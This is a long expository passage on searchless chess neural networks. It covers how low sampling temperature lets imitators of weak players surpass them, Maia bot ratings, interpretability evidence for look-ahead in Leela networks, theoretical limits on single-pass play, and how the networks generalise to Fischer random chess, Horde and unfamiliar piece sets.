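Lowering the temperature produced an average gain of only 2.15 percentage points per move. It made little difference in most positions, but in a few the gain was more than 5 points. In one of these, White had pinned a black rook against the queen, and every reply except moving the rook to e4 lost a lot of material. As the temperature fell, the network's probability shifted from the losing replies to the rook move. The network made about 38 moves per game, so it had many chances to meet such a position.

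Even at the lowest temperature, the network missed Stockfish's best move about 70 percent of the time and chose a move outside the top five a third of the time. So the move that wins its vote is usually not the best one, as it always is in the idealised cases. The network plays better mainly because it makes fewer serious mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't quite match the experiment, because the networks write moves one character at a time and the temperature acts on each character. In effect, a network picks which kind of piece to move before it picks where to move it. Suppose the right move is a pawn move with a probability of 40 percent, and the twelve scattered errors are all queen moves, with a combined probability of 60 percent. At low temperature, the network then writes Q first and ends up with an error.

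### How reliable the ratings are

The claim that a network surpassed its sources depends on comparing its rating with the ratings of people on Lichess, but the networks did not play against people. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to link the two sets of ratings. They first had three weakened versions of Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, which have ratings there. This gave Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5 ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with stated margins of 45 to 59 points. Each network then played 100 games against each level.

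A player rated 1500 should score about 43 percent against Stockfish level 1, 12 percent against level 3 and 2 percent against level 5. Each network's rating therefore depends mostly on the 100 games against level 1. With 300 games, the margin of error is about 55 points either way, not counting any error in the ratings of the Stockfish levels. The top of the scale is especially uncertain, because the strongest Maia bot is rated only about 1650 and should score about 6 percent against level 5.

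An error of 200 points in this chain could erase the lead of the network limited to 1300, but not that of the network limited to 1000, which is more than twice as large. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an imitator of very weak players can surpass them, and weaker evidence that the same happens at 1300.

### Why the effect stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues think that the network limited to 1500 failed to surpass its players because their moves were less varied. They write that a 1000-rated player can be seen as a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player cannot be seen as a noisy 2000-rated one. If so, removing the noise from weak players' moves produces play at about 1500, while removing it from 1500-rated players' moves changes little because those moves contain less noise.

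To check this, they measured the entropy of the moves people chose, which is high when many moves are about equally popular and zero when everyone plays the same one. They divided it by its largest possible value for the number of legal moves. As they expected, the average was highest in the games limited to 1000, and it fell at 1300 and again at 1500.

The measurement is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. It covers only about 3,000 positions for each limit, because a position had to occur more than 100 times in a million games, and such positions come mostly from openings and endings. Entropy is also high when players are choosing among several good moves, and then there are no errors to remove. Nor does entropy show whether players make the same errors. The group above with scattered errors has an entropy of 3.1 bits. In another group, 10 percent of players might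 find the right move, 15 percent share one mistake, and the rest be spread over 15 other moves at 5 percent each. That group's entropy is higher, at 4.0 bits, but its vote would pick the shared mistake.

A more recent test counts against the idea that all three networks finished at about the same level because a text-based network of this size can't play much better than 1500, whoever it learns from. Badanin had CHSM8, a 210-million-parameter network trained on games between players rated at least 1800, play 200 games against each of several other networks, with both sides always choosing their most probable legal move. CHSM8 beat the network limited to 1500 by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, a lead of 363 Elo points. It led one of Karvonen's networks, which is the same size as the limited network and also reads games as text, by only 166 points. This puts Karvonen's network about 200 points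 above the limited one, so size alone did not hold the limited network back. The training data are the likelier cause, though differences in the training procedure may also have contributed.

### The Maia bots

The idea for the experiment came from Maia. Zhang and Malach write that they had noticed the weakest Maia bot, trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, consistently playing at around 1500. Three of the nine networks play on Lichess as bots, and their ratings are a more direct test than the chain of calibrations because they come from games in the pool where the human players earned theirs. In May and June 2024, Lichess listed these ratings:

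| Bot | Rating of the players it learned from | Blitz | Rapid | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1432 | 1513 | 1582 (classical) |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | – | 1662 | 1657 (bullet) |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1644 | – | – |

Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, from bullet, with about a minute per player, to classical. Maia's training games were blitz or slower. Even maia1's lowest rating is 233 points above every player in its training band. On its Lichess page, maia5 was about 60 points above its band. But maia9 was once rated 1644, more than 250 points below the weakest players it learned from, and its rating was still only 1686 by April 2026.

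Anderson and colleagues wrote that every Maia plays above the level of its training band, because playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes. The later ratings support this claim for maia1 and, more weakly, for maia5, but contradict it for maia9. The ratings of maia1 and maia9 differ by 212 points, although the players they imitate are 800 points apart.

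A test on puzzles found even less difference. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 gave the networks for 1100, 1500 and 1900 a set of 20,552 Lichess puzzles, each attempted by people at least 20,000 times. When only complete solutions counted, the networks performed at ratings of 1336, 1362 and 1363. The blogger had hoped to grade human errors by finding the weakest Maia network that avoided them, but gave up the idea because the networks usually agreed, whether right or wrong.

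Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. Choosing the most probable move removes many of the weak players' lapses, so maia1 plays better than the people it imitates. Stronger players have fewer lapses to remove, and the network may miss moves that they find by calculation. Another bot on the site, maia9_30n, had a bullet rating of 1884. Its name suggests that it is the maia9 network with a search of 30 positions per move. If so, a very small search closes most of the gap between the network and the players it imitates, although ratings at different speeds are only roughly comparable.

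These ratings also have weaknesses. The bots learned from games played between 2017 and 2019, and Lichess ratings in general may have shifted by 2024. People who choose to play bots may not be typical players, and some may have learned to exploit a bot's habits. These problems could easily account for maia5's 60-point difference. They are less likely to explain both maia1's large gain and maia9's large loss, because a general shift in ratings would move both bots in the same direction.

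### Imitating much stronger players

In games that Allie's developers arranged against people rated about 2500, always choosing the most probable move (temperature zero) instead of sampling raised Allie's performance rating by 124 points. The margin of error on the difference is about 70 points, so the gain is probably real, but it closed only about a third of the gap between Allie and the players it was imitating.

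The shortfall is much larger with the world's best players. Badanin continued training CHSM8 on games by players rated at least 2200, which brought it to a rating of 1890 against a version of Stockfish limited to 2000. Badanin then made 14 copies of this network and trained each on the games of one top player. All the copies stayed within 40 points of the original when they always chose their most probable move.

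The copy of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura improved the most at predicting its player's moves, from about 54 to 57 percent accuracy, but its rating fell to 1850. At that rating, it would be expected to score about 30 percent against an opponent that Nakamura would beat almost every time. A low temperature can remove occasional lapses from a good copy of a player, but it can't add strong moves that the network fails to predict, and these networks fail to predict too many of Nakamura's.

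### Other ways past the experts

The vote can only choose among moves to which the network already gives some probability, and in the idealised theory those are moves that some of the players would have made. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they "do not present evidence that low temperature sampling leads to novel abstract reasoning", only that it removes errors. They also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures, which shows that the adjustment helps outside chess. It does not show that the models surpassed the people who wrote the training text, because the study did not compare them.

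Abreu and colleagues call the removal of errors *skill denoising* and distinguish it from two other ways an imitator could surpass its sources. In *skill selection*, different people know different things, and the model answers each question as the people who know about it would. In *skill generalization*, the model combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

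They tested all three on invented facts so they could control exactly what each expert knew. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the people and places with fictional ones. They then had simulated experts write paragraphs about these entities, mixing true and false statements, and trained a language model to predict the text.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but close to 20 percent at a temperature of 1. As in chess when errors are scattered, the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a question has 50 possible wrong answers, about 20 experts give the right answer and one or two give each wrong one.

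In the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects. Each expert knew only certain subjects and had correct knowledge of 1 or 10 percent of all the facts. The researchers also varied how strongly the experts preferred to write about what they knew. With enough experts and a strong enough preference, the model answered almost every question correctly. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not understand. This matches the condition for two players, where those who are right have to supply more of the data. In chess, this could happen if players who understand a type of position steer their games towards it and others avoid it.

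Answering questions that no single expert could answer was much harder. For example, one expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, and the researchers would ask where the novel's writer was born. After training on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know, a model with one billion parameters answered 34 percent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37 percent. The model knew nearly all of the single facts, so its failures came from combining them.

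An imitator could find a chess move that was beyond all of its players only by generalizing, and neither the rating-capped models nor the Maia bots provide evidence of such generalization. In the experiment with invented facts, accuracy rose above 60 percent when the model wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the author's name, before giving its answer. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, because the model then has to answer two questions in a row, each of which some expert can answer. Search does something similar in chess by producing the intermediate position, which the network can then evaluate directly.

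## Whether the networks look ahead inside a single pass

Researchers have examined the internal activity of searchless networks to find out whether they work out future moves or rely on learned patterns. Most of this work studies Leela's policy network, which was trained to predict the visit counts of a search. If that network looks ahead, it learned to do so from search results, so networks trained on human moves may not do the same.

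Leela's network suits this kind of study because every layer keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the board's 64 squares. The layers pass information between squares through a mechanism called *attention*. Researchers can therefore test which squares affect a decision, and whether these include squares that only become important later in the game.

### Three tests on hard puzzles

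In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela network with about 109 million parameters, using tactical puzzles with a single winning line. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate on the third move, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

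"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that a large Leela network solved and a tiny one did not. The large network had to give at least 50 percent probability to each of the player's moves in the solution, and the tiny one no more than 10 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. The puzzles were chosen this way because easy positions may need no look-ahead, and a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the winning line at all. The results therefore describe hard puzzles the network gets right, and do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

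The first test copies activations from one position into another. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed the large network's output but hardly affected the tiny network's. They then ran the large network on the original board, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this makes the network's answer worse, that square held information necessary for the original answer.

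They measured the damage as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Swapping the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 percent to 13. Swapping the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50 percent to 37. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's destination in the middle layers and the first move's destination in the late ones. A network that worked back from a future move to the present one would show this order.

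The second test disables attention links. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, and each head has 4,096 links, one for every ordered pair of squares (including a square with itself). One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Cutting only that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

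In other heads, the links follow the moves of a particular kind of piece. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers cut the links leading out of the third move's destination, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. If a rook was going to h4, for example, they cut the rook links from h4, except the one to the square it would come from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Cutting the links for other kinds of piece, or from a random square, had little effect. So before any rook is on h4, the network apparently uses information about what a rook there would do.

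For the third test, the researchers trained a simple formula to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations and the first move's destination. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of formula trained on a network with random parameters. This result shows only that the information is present, but the other two tests provide evidence that the network uses it.

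Together, the three tests are strong evidence that the network represents later moves as well as the current position. They are weaker evidence about how it finds those moves. A player who has seen many similar checkmates may recognise the knight sacrifice and remember the final rook move without calculating, and a network could do the same. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know the exact algorithm.

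The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. When the reply landed elsewhere, the effects were generally much weaker, and cutting the special link in layer 12 did less damage than cutting all the other links in that head.

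The tests found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply. This matters for positions like the rook ending, where White must foresee Black's rook landing on e1. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the player's move look worse. If anything, it should make the move look better. If the second explanation is right, the test could miss attention to replies, and the network's ability to foresee a refutation remains largely untested.

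### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. In most kinds of puzzle, swapping activations on the fifth move's destination square changed the network's choice, though the effect ranged from strong to barely noticeable. A simple formula could be used to predict the seventh move from the network's activations with low accuracy, but more accurately than from a random network's. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

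The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It responded most strongly when a piece moved to a square, the opponent moved to the same square, and the player's next move went somewhere else. Its response was much the same whether this sequence began on the first move or the third. A general method of looking ahead would use one mechanism at several distances in this way. But this head was more active when checkmate was near, while another head in the same layer was more active when it was not. This specialisation also fits a network that has learned a large collection of tactical patterns.

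Planning usually involves comparing options as well as following one line. To test whether the network compares options, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it was split almost evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. So it seems to take later moves in both lines into account, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution.

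Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference may be one of degree. Matching a pattern that includes the player's next two moves is already partly a search, while a method that applies only to certain capture sequences falls short of general planning. These studies show a limited form of internal planning, in which the network represents some future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

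### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Even when the network represents the winning line, it may play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes experiments in which researchers read a move from every layer of the same Leela network. They did this by switching off all the later layers and passing the unfinished result to the part of the network that chooses moves. They then had these partial networks play a tournament, on the same scale as the one in which Leela's full policy was rated 2292. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

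| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 rating points, more than all the earlier layers together. The middle layers may contain more information about the position than their ratings reflect, because their results normally go to later layers and don't have to be in a form that the output can use.

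The researchers then looked for puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the correct move but the full network did not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent. About half of those checkmates are mates in two. The full network usually chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

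An earlier layer could have chosen the right move by luck. The early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and 76.9 percent of the correct moves in these puzzles are checks, so a simple preference for checks would often succeed. To find out whether the network was also looking ahead, the researchers repeated all three earlier tests on these puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important. Cutting the special link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple formula identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. The look-ahead signals were therefore still present, though somewhat weaker by some measures.

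Just before the final step of the last layer, 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles were still solved. The researchers also cut the look-ahead link in puzzles where swapping activations had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the correct move. This removed the preference in only 29.9 percent of them. In the rest, other signals were enough to support the correct move, possibly other forms of look-ahead or simpler tactical patterns.

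The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was overriding the solutions. They used king-safety and threat formulas from an old version of Stockfish to score the moves each layer favoured, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety. They then altered the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered the solutions to 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

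The change also raised the network's accuracy on 10,000 general Lichess puzzles from 88.6 to about 92.5 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 puzzles were forgotten, or roughly 40 percent of the network's failures before the change.

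The altered network also solved some puzzles that no layer had solved. It plays more boldly, and bold moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so it may have found some solutions for the first time. The 71.7 percent figure is good evidence that caution helps cause the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had already calculated every solution it recovered.

The quiet moves were not accurate predictions of what a search would choose. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move. They think caution works well in the positions Leela trained on and that the network applies it too widely. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move its policy chose, so a program that compared values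 instead of using the policy would rarely make the same mistake.

The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, though they ran causal tests on only one network. Their results mean that a wrong move doesn't prove the network failed to find the right one. Evidence of look-ahead is also a limited guide to play, because the network can represent a winning line correctly and still reject it.

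### Judging several moves at once

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a newer Leela network. The researchers approximated the network's layers with thousands of simpler components, many of which respond to something a chess player would recognise, such as an enemy knight or a square from which the queen can give check. They then removed components one at a time to see which affected the probability of a given move.

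For each position, the 100 components that most influenced the network's top move were compared with the 100 that most influenced its second choice. On average, the two groups shared about 13 components, or 7.05 percent of the combined set. The overlap was only 1.63 percent when the network clearly preferred one move, and 8.39 percent when it had no clear preference. Removing a component also affected others that supported the same move much more than those that supported the rival move.

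BT4 thus seems to assess candidate moves in parallel, through largely separate pathways. This does not show that the network looks ahead, because it could be scoring each move using its own set of patterns. The network's design also encourages this separation, since it calculates a move's final score from the activations on just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands.

This kind of assessment can go wrong, as in a position where White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can capture a pawn on h7 with checkmate. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8 percent. It had used some of the right information, since the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent when the researchers altered the activations to make h7 look as if a black rook defended it.

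Disabling the component that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised BT4's probability for the checkmating capture to 90.6 percent. The pawn protects the white queen on h3 but has nothing to do with the mate. The researchers think BT4 gave too much weight to such defensive relationships, which made it more likely to miss the immediate win. This explanation resembles the one given for the forgotten puzzles, excessive caution, but it comes from a single case study. Any program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have played the capture.

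BT4 rarely misses a mate in one. The researchers tested it without search on 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each of the first four lengths below and 5,000 for the last:

| Puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mate in one | 99.6% |
| Mate in two | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 89.0% |
| Mate in four | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 70.7% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to make a mistake. If a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is correct, an accuracy of 70.7 percent over five moves corresponds to about 93 percent per move. That is still well below 99.6 percent, so the longer puzzles probably contain harder moves too.

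BT4's accuracy declines gradually as mates get longer, as we might expect from learned patterns or from look-ahead that follows only a few promising lines. A program that searched every line to a fixed depth would solve all mates within that depth and do much worse beyond it. Solving a mate in five doesn't mean that the network calculated all nine moves by the two sides in advance. It chooses again after each reply, so it can succeed by finding a strong check every time until the checkmate is close enough to detect.

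### A network trained on human moves

These studies of Leela do not show whether a network needs search results in its training data to learn look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the DeepMind network may look ahead too, but testing it would not answer this question, because it was also trained on search results.

Maia-3 would be a better test because it learned from human games. People plan, so a network that predicts their moves might learn to look ahead. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied what changes inside the network when its rating input rises from 700 to 2500. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much a move's score changed. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these effects, gives the typical depth at which attention influences the move.

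Litman first examined forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. These shifts are substantial for a network with only eight layers. Litman notes a parallel with people, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

The parallel may be superficial, because the shift also occurred for quiet moves and even for blunders that became less likely as the rating rose. If the deeper layers were following longer lines, the first move of a mate in three should shift more than the move that gives mate in one. Litman measured the shift for each kind of puzzle relative to the best other move in the same position. It was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The shift for sacrifices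 was indistinguishable from zero.

These results suggest that Maia-3 uses its later layers to recognise more specialised patterns when it imitates stronger players. Litman did not test for signals of future moves, so the results neither rule out look-ahead nor provide evidence for it. The evidence for look-ahead still comes from networks that learned from a search.

### Limits on a single pass

Any look-ahead in a single pass must be highly selective about which lines it covers. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves. A 15-layer network produces only 960 lists of activations, one for each square in each layer, and everything it computes about the position has to fit in them. Each step of look-ahead that depends on an earlier one also needs further layers.

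This gives a reason to expect deeper networks to play better. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. For the published version of their work, they repeated their depth experiment with up to 32 layers, again giving every network the same number of parameters:

| Layers | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
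| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The four-layer result probably comes from a failed training run, since four layers did much better than two in the first version. Otherwise, accuracy rises steeply at first and levels off at about 16 layers. Each figure is based on 1,000 puzzles. The margin of error for the three deepest networks is roughly 2.5 points, so the differences among them could be due to chance.

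The gains from extra depth may not come from look-ahead, because recognising complex patterns also takes several steps. The levelling-off is also ambiguous, because the researchers had to make the deeper networks narrower to keep the number of parameters constant, so each layer could hold less information. The networks were also small, with about 9 million parameters, and a larger network might benefit from more than 16 layers.

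Complexity theory sets a firmer limit, though for a generalised form of chess. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of n by n squares, with more pieces as the board grows and without the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves with no capture or pawn move. They proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with some power of n. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, because an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for solving them all.

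Mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXPTIME cannot be solved in *polynomial time*, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. So no polynomial-time procedure can judge every position in generalised chess correctly. Perfect play depends on such judgments. For example, a player choosing between a certain draw and an attack that might win or lose needs to know the result of the attack to choose correctly.

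The limit applies to neural networks too. If a polynomial-time procedure builds a polynomial-size network for each board size, then building and running the right network takes polynomial time, so these networks cannot all play perfectly. The proof does not cover networks whose parameters take longer than polynomial time to find. In principle, an enormous amount of search during training might produce small networks that play perfectly, although most complexity theorists doubt that such networks exist for problems this hard.

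The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as n increases, but ordinary chess fixes n at eight, so none of this settles what a network can do there. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a table of the best move in each would allow perfect play with a single lookup per move. Such a table would be far too large to build, but the theorem does not determine how much smaller a network could be and still play as well. The theorem also concerns the hardest positions on very large boards, and a network can win nearly all its games without meeting such positions.

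## Positions and rules unlike the training games

Strange positions and new rules make it easier to distinguish calculation from learned patterns, which usually lead to the same good move in ordinary positions. A search program that has the rules can work through moves and replies on a board nobody has seen before, although its evaluations may be less accurate than usual. A searchless network has to generalise from the positions in its training data.

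Search programs can't adapt to every rule change on their own. Stockfish, for example, can't play a variant in which one side has no king until someone programs the new goal. But once the goal is programmed, a search program can calculate moves without any example games of the variant.

### Fischer random chess

Fischer random chess, or Chess960, keeps the usual pieces and goal but shuffles the back row into one of 960 arrangements, the same for both sides. Memorised openings become almost useless, but forks, pins and checkmates work as before.

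The 9M network's rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1539 would be expected to score about 5 percent against one rated 2054. But Lichess rates the two games separately, so different opponents may account for part of the drop. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle, but they tested only the smallest of the three.

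Schultz and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by running tournaments in both games with the same Stockfish levels. They included a network by Ruoss and colleagues, apparently the largest one. Its expected score against Stockfish level 10 was about 70 percent in normal chess and 60 percent in Fischer random chess. Its rating fell by 162 points, but the Stockfish levels just above and below it also fell, by 84 points each, so it lost 78 points relative to them. Schultz and colleagues' own network, which had also trained on Fischer random positions, fell by 89 points, almost the same as Stockfish. The larger network therefore seems to handle Fischer random chess much better than the 9M one, and a network that has trained on shuffled positions can avoid almost any loss relative to Stockfish.

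### Whether the networks know the rules

A network may play badly in an unfamiliar position even if it has learned how the pieces move. To test separately whether it has learned the rules, researchers let it choose from every move that can occur in chess (1,968 in Ruoss and colleagues' notation) and count how often its top choice is legal. Their best-move network chose a legal move in 100 percent of opening positions, 99.6 percent of puzzles and 99.5 percent of ordinary test positions. For the action-value network, the figures were 0, 10.5 and 0.5 percent. Choosing at random would give about 1.5 percent.

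The action-value network fails this test because Stockfish evaluated only legal moves, so training never corrected the network's estimates for illegal ones. In the rook ending, no training example covers White's rook jumping over the pawn on d5, so the network could give that jump any value. With more than 1,900 illegal moves, at least one nearly always gets a higher value than every legal move. This does no harm in games because the program gives the network only legal moves to evaluate. The best-move network learned the rules as a by-product, since the best move is always legal. However, it could pass the test without recognising every legal move in a position.

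General-purpose language models have much more trouble. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested them on well-known opening positions, positions reached by 20 random moves, and boards with randomly placed pieces. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash chose an illegal move in 0.2 percent of the opening positions, 8.2 percent of the random-move positions and 51.6 percent of the randomly placed boards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent, though some of its errors were badly written moves rather than impossible ones.

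Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models generalise poorly, because the rules are the same on every board. The random boards are also harder, partly because the side to move is often in check, which makes most of its moves illegal. But difficulty alone does not explain the rise well, since the top choice of Schultz and colleagues' network was legal 99.6 percent of the time on random boards that could never occur in a real game. They had trained that network to list legal moves and to work out the position after a move, so predictors can learn rules that hold on strange boards if their training examples require it.

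### Pieces the network had never seen together

The most detailed tests come from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best moves on the dataset that Ruoss and colleagues released. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only after a pawn promotes, and they made up 0.43 percent of the data.

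Mészáros and colleagues then tested the network on about 1,000 positions of each kind they had removed, on the starting positions of Fischer random chess, and on artificial boards where White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king. They did not restrict the network to legal moves.

| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
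| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Fischer random starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, meaning one that was shielding its own king from attack. Pins occurred in 342 of those puzzles, so the network usually handled them correctly.

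The puzzles provide the fairest comparison, since usually only one move works. Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret because it depends on how many good moves a position offers. The network completely solved 58.8 percent of the familiar puzzles and 54.7 percent of those with sets of pieces it had never seen. With 1,000 puzzles of each kind, this difference could be due to chance. The network's tactical skill therefore carried over almost fully to the unfamiliar puzzles.

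In game positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the model agreed with Stockfish's first choice only about half as often as in familiar positions. This may reflect harmless choices between winning moves. A player with an extra queen can often win in many ways, although Mészáros and colleagues argue that agreement should be easier in such positions because they come late in the game, when there are fewer good moves. Stockfish chooses the quickest win, but the training labels did not favour quicker checkmates, because Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced checkmate the same value and chosen arbitrarily among ties. Familiar positions with an equally large advantage would make a better comparison.

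For the Fischer random starts, the top-ten figure overstates the model's skill. White has at most 20 legal moves, so a random mover would pick a top-ten move at least half the time. The first-choice figure understates the model's skill, because several opening moves are usually about equally good.

The network opened with d4 or c4, which are standard first moves in normal chess, in 72 percent of the 959 arrangements. Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28 percent. The network's move matched Stockfish's 22.7 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent if it had picked moves with the same frequencies but ignored where the pieces stood. This suggests that the network relied heavily on standard opening moves but took some account of the arrangement.

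On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network agreed with Stockfish about as often as a random mover would. If such a board has 60 legal moves, a random mover would pick Stockfish's first choice 1.7 percent of the time and one of its top ten 17 percent. Mészáros and colleagues count this result as a failure to adapt. It probably is one, but White's advantage is so large that many of the moves Stockfish ranked lower must also win.

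### Complete games of two variants

Complete games measure playing strength better, because a harmless disagreement with Stockfish costs nothing. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play 100 games against each of the five weakest levels of Stockfish, in normal and in Fischer random chess. They also tested it on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. Their opponent for Horde was Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. The network also played on Lichess, where its games of normal chess were mostly bullet:

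| | Normal chess | Fischer random | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Score against the engines | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among the six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranks | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

Against the engines, the fall from 61 to 36 percent corresponds to a loss of about 180 Elo points. The true loss may be larger, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Fischer random games, so the network did not have to play the least familiar part.

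On Lichess, however, the network did about as well in Fischer random chess as in normal chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the starting position hurts them as much as it hurts the network, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way in both games. This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. People made up 57 percent of the network's opponents in Fischer random chess but only 14 percent in normal bullet games, and searchless networks can earn much higher ratings against people than against bots. The Fischer random opponents had an average rating of 2041. If they had all been that strong, the network's rating of 1571 would predict a score of about 6 percent, but it scored 30 percent. Either its opponents varied greatly in strength or its rating is too low.

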